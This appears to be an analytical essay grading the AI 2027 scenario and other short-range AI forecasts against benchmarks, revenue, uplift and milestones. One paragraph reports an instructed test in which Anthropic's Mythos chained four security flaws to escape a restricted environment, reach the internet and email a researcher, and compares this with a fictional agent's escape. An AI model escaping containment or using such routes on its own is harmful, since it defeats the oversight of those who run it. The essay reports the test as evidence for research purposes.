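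A wrong starting value can distort a pace multiplier even when growth is close to what was predicted. Suppose a scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5, but it actually rises from 1.0 to 1.25. Measured from the scenario's starting value, uplift gained 0.05 of the predicted 0.3, a pace of 17%. Measured from the actual starting value, it gained 0.25, a pace of 83%. These numbers are invented, but the project's own figure for uplift was also 17%, and one of the graders gave the same explanation for it in a discussion on Second Thoughts. The grader said the figure was low mostly because of a changed view of the level of uplift, not of its growth.

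Some of the rise from 65% in February to 75% in August may come from changes in the method. The project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also stopped grading the computing power of the scenario's fictional Chinese company, for lack of data. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but the two grades then cover different predictions, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean AI progress sped up.

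The largest error in August was AI 2027's prediction that the public would pay much more attention to AI. The survey chosen to measure this showed no increase. The authors wondered if they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed to them a bigger topic than a year earlier. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, a reader replied that he trusted the survey more than their impressions, because they mostly hear from people who already care about AI. One author conceded that public attention doesn't make AI more capable and perhaps shouldn't affect a forecast of when milestones arrive. Excluding it can change the forecast a lot. If five categories average 0.9 and a sixth scores zero, the overall pace is 0.75. Leaving out the sixth raises the pace to 0.9 and moves the Automated Coder from August to March 2027.

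Qualitative predictions are easier to meet. The project judged most of its qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace, such as the prediction that companies would advertise agents that book things for their users. It admitted that one passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when the scenario came out. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* objected that claims about whether a model is "aligned" can't be graded until something goes wrong.

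FutureSearch, which contributed to the scenario's timelines forecast, made a looser comparison in its own review after one year, between a test of Anthropic's Mythos and a passage about what the fictional Agent-2 could do if it escaped. Researchers had told Mythos to try to break out of a restricted environment. It combined four security flaws, reached the internet and emailed one of the researchers. These skills are similar to Agent-2's, but Mythos was following an instruction, so the test is weak evidence about whether a model would try to escape on its own.

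Still, the authors acknowledged that several qualitative predictions had failed. They found the leading American companies zero to two months apart, rather than the predicted three to nine. As far as they knew, China hadn't merged its AI projects by August 2026, although its best models were about seven months behind on the ECI, close to the predicted six. They also thought Anthropic and OpenAI hadn't reached the security level the scenario describes for mid-2026, partly because the companies couldn't protect themselves against their own agents.

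### Outside checks

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review written in autumn 2025, found that the scenario's specific predictions for August had come true in September, and called them "a tad late". August was four months after the scenario's publication, so a one-month delay means progress ran at 4/5, or 0.8, of the predicted pace. That is higher than the project's own grade, but it covers a few benchmark scores over a very short period. For one of them, the reviewer initially used a newer version of the benchmark than the one in the scenario.

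The accuracy of the predictions for the first few months is weak evidence about the rest of the scenario. Many forecasters expected agents to improve gradually in 2025. AI 2027 differs from their forecasts mainly in what happens once agents speed up research, so the most informative tests come in 2027.

Naam judges the scenario's time horizons much more harshly. In a central run of the model behind AI 2027, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. He estimated the horizon for OpenAI's real work in the autumn at 16 minutes, 450 times shorter. Even if the company's researchers are ten times as fast as the programmers whose speed METR measures, the gap is still a factor of 45.

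Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a smaller gap. It estimates that time horizons on randomly selected tasks at AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that this difference isn't growing quickly. On software tasks that are cheap and easy to check, it estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's. Whether AI is ahead of a predicted time horizon can therefore depend on which tasks the grader considers.

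The scenario's time horizon looks too long even on benchmarks. The ECI-based estimate was about nine hours, roughly a thirteenth of the scenario's 120. Going from one hour to 120 within 2026 would have taken seven doublings, but a four-month doubling time gives only three. The February grade of 1.04 was correct for the part of the scenario's curve that had already passed, but the curve was about to become much steeper. When that happens, a pace multiplier can fall quickly even if real progress does not slow.

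### Five months ahead

In November 2026 the project announced that AI development was ahead of the scenario in one respect after all. Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later.

The November claim is consistent with the earlier grade of 75% because it covers only uplift, AI's contribution to the speed of progress. In mid-August, 16 and a half months after publication, a pace of 75% put reality about four months behind the scenario. By November, uplift had advanced 24 scenario months in 19 real ones, a pace of about 126%, though in February it had been among the metrics furthest behind.

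METR's figure can't be compared directly with AI 2027, because the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026 refers to software research. If software accounts for half of overall progress, as in the earlier example, a software speed-up of 1.9 makes overall progress 1.45 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × 1.9). An overall speed-up of 1.7 would need software to improve 2.4 times as fast, so on these assumptions reality is ahead of the scenario.

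But the lead depends on METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If AI causes only half of it, its contribution is 1.4, about what the scenario predicts for now. With the 80% share but METR's lower estimate for all developers together, AI contributes about 1.3, and the scenario is still ahead of reality. So I would treat "five months ahead" as one plausible reading of METR's data rather than a new grade for the whole scenario.

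AI could also be ahead of the scenario on uplift while behind it on time horizon. An author at Redwood Research now thinks AI is more useful for research at lower levels of capability than he expected. If he is right, the scenario overestimated how long agents can work alone and underestimated how much weaker agents help. The feedback loop could then start on schedule with less capable agents than the scenario describes.

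### How the authors' dates moved

The table gives the two best-documented forecasters' medians. AC is the Automated Coder and SAR the Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes later.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 (exact milestone unclear) | 2030 |
| Winter 2025–26 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
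| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

Comparing AC in August with SAR in November would make the latest change look smaller than it was. Lifland's median for SAR moved about three years earlier in three months. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* also gives a median of January 2029 for AC from its third author, Brendan Halstead.

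The ranges were wide throughout. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland therefore gave AC a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2027, even though his median was 2030.

Many newspapers misreported the December revision. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delay of about three years. 一色 (2026), in the Japanese trade press article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, described a delay of about four, from 2027 to May 2031. According to a post by the authors, copied on Longterm Wiki, several articles had mistakenly compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's result for median inputs. Lifland's own median had moved by about two years. Kokotajlo also described his own change as about two years, "from 2027 to 2029", in a comment on the December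 update recorded on the AI Futures Project page.

AI Futures Project said its new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's report on Anthropic suggests this speed-up was already large less than a year later. The article in Japanese instead attributes the later dates to shortages of power, data centres and chips.

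Some changes had more to do with the definition of the goal than with new measurements. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought AC would require from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, this saves

log₂(3) × 4 months ≈ 6.3 months

or about a third of the change in his median. It is a legitimate revision, but a critic can't check it against the trend in the way that they could check a new doubling time.

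The forecasts' conditions also changed. The authors did not all agree until August to ignore possible government intervention when setting their dates, though some had already been doing so. This change could make an author's date earlier even if their view of the technology stayed the same.

### The surprise of November 2026

Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had a probability below 4%. One miss of this size isn't damning, since anyone who makes many predictions will get a few badly wrong. But it matters much more than a wrong forecast of OpenAI's valuation would have, because AI's contribution to research is central to this model and largely determines when SAR arrives.

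Lifland and colleagues considered both wrong input values and mistakes in the model's structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary. According to AI Futures Project, Halstead had already warned in the August update that the model's compute and staff data hadn't been updated since December 2025. He also mentioned a rumoured backlog of pre-training gains that could make progress in 2026 faster than the trend.

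Research taste was another warning, though the group didn't use measurements of it to set its dates. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on tasks where taste can be checked. These results weren't public, and tasks with checkable answers may be the easiest part of the job. Lifland responded by raising his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale. Kokotajlo's estimate was already 3. The runs that matched METR's estimate mostly had unusually good research taste, so the August model may have had the right mechanism with values that were too low. However, a speed-up from better data or more staff would look similar in METR's figures.

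Other specialists also expected less. Zvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected a large speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so a quirk of one simulation can't be the only cause of the mistake. But about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

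### Good updating or a weak model

Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters should have updated their forecasts earlier, and that many of the November updates corrected a past failure to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their internal progress. He asks whether people should be so sensitive to a few points on one graph. He also worries that some have now gone too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility.

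His first criticism has some merit, but company statements were much weaker evidence than METR's access to internal data. Anthropic has an interest in describing its models as powerful, and surveys of its staff had reported much more uplift than most forecasters believed. A forecaster could reasonably give the companies' claims some weight in August and much more in November, after METR had examined the data, although a change of three years suggests that the August weight was too low.

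Frequent revisions aren't a fault in themselves. Forecasters who use their evidence well can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made it. Kokotajlo's median meets this standard, since it moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. The three consecutive revisions toward earlier dates in 2026 are more suspicious, but three are too few to establish a pattern.

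The size of the changes can also be tested. If a forecaster is well calibrated and starts with a probability p for some event, the squares of all later changes should on average add up to

p(1 − p)

by the time the outcome is known. Suppose someone gives SAR in 2027 a 20% chance in August and 60% in November. The square of this one change is 0.4² = 0.16, and the expected total for the whole period is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. One report has used up all the movement that the forecaster should have expected until the end of 2027. That can happen after exceptionally good evidence. If the probability fell back to 20% in February and rose again in May, the total would be three times as high, and it would be fair to conclude that the forecaster overreacts to news.

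A reader pointed out in August that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts hadn't converged despite years of new data, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. In November both put SAR in 2027. Both had used the same report, so it is difficult to tell how much of their agreement was about AI and how much came from shared trust in METR's estimate.

A second measurement could distinguish between the two. On the path with a 3.3-month doubling time described earlier, AI's gain would double from 0.7 in November to 1.4 in mid-February 2027, giving a speed-up of 2.4. If an outside team with similar access found something close to that, the November revision would look like a good update. If it still found 1.7, the model would have been wrong again, this time by predicting too large a speed-up, and a SAR in 2027 would become considerably less likely. In February 2026 the authors guessed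 that even at the end of the year it would be hard to be confident about whether AI would take off in 2027. That still seems right, given how much their November dates rely on one redacted report.

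## How other short-range AI forecasts turned out

One scenario's record isn't enough to tell whether AI forecasters tend to be too early or too late, so the table lists other forecasts, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Hypermind and Metaculus are websites that combine many users' forecasts. Jacob Steinhardt is a Berkeley professor whose research group created the MATH benchmark, a set of competition mathematics problems. AI Digest is a publication that Lifland co-founded. The State of AI Report (2026) is an annual industry review that ends with about ten predictions for the following year.

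| Forecaster | Made | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI authors | 2018 to 2025 | 1 year | 69 predictions | 33 hits, 13 partial hits, 23 misses | Themselves |
| Metaculus users | From 2019 | 6 months to over 6 years | 111 questions about AI progress | Benchmark scores rose faster than forecast; compute and paper counts rose more slowly | Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the forecasts |
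| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2021 | Up to 5 years | AI beats people at the game Diplomacy in 2025 | Late 2022 | Scott Alexander, later his co-author |
| Hypermind users | August 2021 | 10 months | Best MATH score of 12.7% | 50.3% | Steinhardt, who ran the contest |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | About 2 years | 9.3% chance of the MATH result that AI achieved | It happened | The tournament's organisers |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | About 3 years | 2.3% chance of gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | The tournament's organisers |
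| Leopold Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | 1 year to over 5 years | Open-source models fade | 3 to 6 months behind the best in mid-2026 | An outside reviewer |
| Ajeya Cotra | December 2024 | 1 year | AI revenue of about $17 billion | About $30.5 billion | Herself |
| AI Digest survey | Around the start of 2025 | 1 year | AI revenue of $16 billion | $30.4 billion | The organisers and Epoch AI |
| Expert panel | April to May 2026 | 8 months | 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by year-end | 3.1 hours by 8 May | The panel's organisers |

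Very few of these forecasts looked two years ahead. The closest are the benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament, which asked about 2024, and some of the Metaculus questions. Steinhardt's contest also asked about June 2023, 22 months ahead, but he evaluated answers that forecasters could update until August 2022. Most of the evidence comes from forecasts about one year ahead, where an error in the growth rate has less time to compound.

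*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate at about two years than at less than one, among the 69 questions with a clear answer. This is limited support for two-year scenarios, because the Metaculus users' forecasts were not very accurate overall. Their average log score was 0.7, where 0 is the score for spreading probability evenly over the whole range. The average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.2. About 30% of the tournament forecasts did no better than the even spread.

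### Benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 and 2022 were far too low. In August 2021 the best model scored 6.9% on MATH. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that Hypermind's users, competing for prizes of $5,000 per question, expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and just over 50% by June 2025. Google published a score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022. On MMLU, the knowledge test, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, which tests whether a model can classify images altered to fool it.

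Hypermind limited how wide a range its users could enter, so the miss looks worse than it was. But Lifland, who took part, thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50% by then.

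A trend line of MATH scores wouldn't have helped in 2021, because hardly any models had been tested on it. A reader suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On one of them, LAMBADA, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew that would have given a jump on MATH a much higher probability. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score at the start of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%.

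Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated AI progress over about two years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that AI achieved on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, while experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. Some superforecasters seem not to have known the current scores. Steinhardt (2023) notes in *AI forecasting two years in* that the superforecasters' first-round 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although AI reached 50% at about the time they answered. He thinks the experts may have done better simply because they had heard the news.

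Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022. A year later, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, and Metaculus did slightly better. When he reviewed his reasoning, he found that he had correctly expected larger models to raise the scores but had forgotten that developers would train them on more data. He had also listed several possible improvements to mathematical ability and assumed that only some would arrive, but most did.

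By 2025 at least one group of forecasters no longer underestimated progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI analysed the AI Digest survey, in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most came to the survey through social media and a newsletter, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience with AI. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The starting values in the table include results for o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. The fifth column gives the pace multiplier from *AI 2027*, which is the actual rise divided by the predicted rise.

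| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 77% |
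| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 | 73% |

The median benchmark forecasts look accurate, but the match on FrontierMath was partly luck. Before o3, the best score was 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3 scored 24%, above the median forecast of people who had answered earlier, so their forecast for the end of 2025 was already too low before the year began. People who answered after o3 guessed somewhat too high, and the two errors nearly cancelled out in the combined median. On SWE-bench Verified, the median was just seven points too high, but the score rose only about 60% as far as forecasters expected.

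The largest underestimate was on Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on it because these might attract scrutiny. The OSWorld result is hard to interpret because a major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks.

Cotra came third in the survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, which she had answered about a week before o3. *AI 2027* was also too high on SWE-bench Verified, so three forecasts by people who expected fast progress were all too high on that test.

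Forecasts from broader panels were still too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel what share of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, AI would solve. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached the 2030 forecast by solving five of the set's 15 problems. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them, which makes the jump less dramatic.

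General forecasters and broad expert panels have repeatedly underestimated benchmark scores, while forecasts from people who already expected fast AI progress were about right or slightly too high in 2025.

### Revenue and public attention

The AI Digest group's biggest underestimate was revenue. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year the three companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the baseline, while revenue really grew 4.75-fold, so the error splits into two parts:

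30.4 / 16 = (6.4 / 4.7) × (4.75 / 3.4) ≈ 1.36 × 1.40 ≈ 1.9

On a logarithmic scale, the outdated baseline and the underestimated growth each account for about half of the error. Epoch AI considers growth the more important cause, because even tripling the correct baseline would have given only $19.2 billion.

Cotra's misreading of the question probably mattered less. The question was about annualised revenue, meaning December's revenue times 12, but she had read it as the total for the year. That total was close to her $17 billion. But she concluded that she had just multiplied the survey's baseline, so the misreading didn't explain her error. *AI 2027* also slightly underestimated revenue for the end of 2025. These misses all concern one year and mostly the same companies, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

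The short-run revenue estimate in Aschenbrenner's essay was too high. The essay sketched an annual rate of about $100 billion, but by spring 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached roughly $45 billion. Revenue is growing several-fold a year, so this comparison could be outdated within months.

Forecasters overestimated how strongly the public would react to AI. The AI Digest group expected the share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem to more than quadruple, but it rose by less than half. Cotra's answer was also too high, and *AI 2027* overestimated the public's reaction too. In 2021 Kokotajlo expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that, according to Astral Codex Ten, didn't happen.

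There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts of AI adoption have been. None of the surveys above included a question about what share of firms or workers would use AI. The closest evidence is the State of AI Report's 75% score on forecasts about products, adoption and company behaviour, which is based on only ten predictions and gives half credit for partial hits.

### Milestones

Luck can greatly affect how well a milestone forecast scores, because the milestone either happens by its date or doesn't. The 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave to Olympiad gold is an example. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the exam usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 only one was hard. The AI systems won gold without solving it. With the usual mix of problems, they might have missed gold, and the forecasters would have scored well while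 being almost as wrong about AI. A year later several systems got full marks, so a harder exam might have delayed the milestone by only a year.

Respondents to the AI Digest survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Many respondents doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework.

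In January 2026 Cotra forecast ten more practical tasks for the end of the year. She gave each easier task about an 80% chance and each harder one about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives their status in mid-August:

| Area | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
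| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a game as good as two named classics | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Disputed |

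If her probabilities were right, about four easier tasks and one harder task should be done by 31 December. By August she counted three easier tasks as done or probably done. She thought that proofs found by AI met the journal paper forecast in spirit, though critics doubted that AI could explain them well enough to write the paper. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but this is a judgement, and AI models helped her with the grading. She also warned that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

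AI reached mathematics milestones earlier than forecast in Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and Cotra's list. No model was close to organizing a wedding, which involves many people and months of messages. A scenario writer should therefore date a milestone in mathematics earlier than one that requires coordinating with other people, even if both would take a person equally long.

### Politics, deals and dated stories

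Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" is known for how much it got right despite being written before ChatGPT existed. Where its timing was wrong, it predicted events too late. AI beat people at Diplomacy more than two years earlier than he expected, and the United States restricted chip exports to China more than a year earlier. The review on Astral Codex Ten appeared in April 2025, before anyone could check the last part of the story, and introduced *AI 2027*, which the reviewer had helped write.

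The State of AI Report made the opposite mistake about the chip dispute, predicting it too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It recorded a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report describes bad timing as the most common fault in its misses. For example, its 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training one model did not come true in its first year but did later.

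They scored their predictions from 2018 to 2024 by subject, giving half credit for partial hits. Research predictions scored 63%, hardware 44%, and investment and geopolitics 38% each. They conclude that they are better at predicting technology than at predicting what governments and dealmakers will do. But investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each, and changing one miss to a hit would have raised either score to 63%. The six policy predictions, which they count separately, scored 67%.

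The two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* also found technology easier to predict than its wider effects. Three of the essay's eight main predictions were on track in mid-2026: AI outpacing college graduates at knowledge work, growth in effective compute, and a surge in capital spending. The verdict on compute relied on Delisle's audit, so it isn't independent evidence. Two predictions were still open, including a formal US government project to build human-level AI, and two were too early to judge.

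Aschenbrenner's one clear miss was his prediction that open-source models would fade. The very best models are still proprietary, but his policy argument also required that rivals be unable to download something nearly as good a few months later. Otherwise, locking up the best models doesn't give a country a lasting advantage. The State of AI Report did better. It predicted that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, and counted the prediction as correct when DeepSeek reported such results for its R1 model.

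### Forecasters against a trend line

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. These results cover all 38 resolved questions, including those on nuclear weapons and carbon capture. Many of these questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, so the no-change rule would do much worse on AI benchmarks alone.

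Three forecasts about AI allow a direct comparison with a slower and a faster trend line:

| Quantity | Forecast | Slower trend | Faster trend | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $19 billion (tripling in a year) | $26 billion (quadrupling) | $30.4 billion |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | Just under 20 hours (doubling every 196 days) | About 105 hours (every 89 days) | About 12 hours in February 2026 |
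| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.4 hours (doubling every 7 months) | 6.4 hours (every 4 months) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |

The middle row is Cotra's forecast. She knew that time horizons might have started to grow faster, but she set her forecast only about four hours above the long-run trend's figure. By March, she guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would exceed 100 hours, close to the faster trend's figure. One reason was that, of the 19 tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time.

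The last row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The experts' median matches the trend in METR's full series, a doubling every seven months, starting from the 1.5 hours that the best model had reached in April. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3.

In each row, the forecasts were near or below the slower line. The final values for 2026 aren't known yet, and one fast year doesn't prove the faster line is always better. But a forecaster who uses the slower line should have a specific reason to expect growth to slow to that rate again.

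### Forecasts of a slowdown

Few people have published a forecast that AI progress would stall, with a date and a number that others could check. Critics usually argue that a method has limits without predicting the best score in two years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) comes closest. After a year without unusually fast progress, its author thought that fully automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a large breakthrough rather than steady progress with known methods. Nobody can grade that forecast until 2028. In 2026 Redwood Research shifted toward expecting faster progress in software. It expects that by the end of the year AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

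Some forecasts imply a slowdown. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Starting from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight in September 2027 even at the slow doubling time of seven months. The experts must therefore have expected growth to slow well below its long-run rate, or expected METR's measurements to fall behind. By Naam's conversion of the ECI, the best models had already passed eight hours by autumn 2026, though his figure comes from an index rather than from METR's tasks.

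The State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because the robots lacked a market, which it calls its worst recent miss. Another prediction, that growth in AI agents' capability would slow in 2026 or 2027 once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute, has another year to come true. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic counts against a slowdown in 2026.

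Participants in the 2022 tournament were cautious about AI but too optimistic about green hydrogen, so their caution didn't reflect a general pessimism about technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Some forecasts about AI were also too high. Metaculus users overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, although their compute questions included a ranking of supercomputers that has little to do with AI.

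### Selection, self-grading and a single boom

These records contain fewer independent tests than questions. Google's 50.3% on MATH counted against the forecasts from Hypermind's users, Samotsvety and the superforecasters' first round, but it was one result from one team. Similarly, 111 people in the AI Digest survey gave a range for revenue, and 42% of those ranges missed because of a single boom.

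Famous forecasts are a biased sample. Suppose 100 people each write a five-year story about AI, and each story has a 3% chance of being mostly right. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

and that is the one people will remember. Kokotajlo's 2021 story was unusually specific, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. A fairer test is what he published after it made him well known, and *AI 2027* has so far run at about three quarters of its predicted pace.

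Some of these forecasters, including Cotra and the State of AI Report team, graded themselves, and someone who later co-wrote with Kokotajlo graded his 2021 story. Such grades are not always lenient. Cotra wrote that she "completely bombed" the revenue question. But the State of AI Report marked as correct its prediction that dedicated AI alignment organisations would receive more than $100 million, because Anthropic had raised $450 million. Anthropic said the money would support safety research, but it also sells AI models, so a stricter grader could have recorded a miss. Publishing the reasons lets readers object. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the expert panel, drew criticism for how it reported one question, and the institute corrected it.

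Hit rates are also hard to judge without knowing how likely the predicted events were. The State of AI Report's 48% could be excellent or poor, depending on those probabilities. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that Metaculus users averaged a Brier score of 0.146 in an AI contest in 2018 and 2019. That is better than answering 50% to every question, but many questions were still open, and the average doesn't show how hard the others were.

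Nearly all the outcomes come from a period in which AI improved quickly, so someone who always chose the highest plausible number would have done well on most questions. Accuracy over one year is also weak evidence of who is right about the longer run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on near-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100.

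Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. To be useful for two-year scenarios, such a tournament should save every forecast as it stood 24 months before the outcome, so that the accuracy of early forecasts can be measured separately from later updates. It should also score a trend line for comparison.
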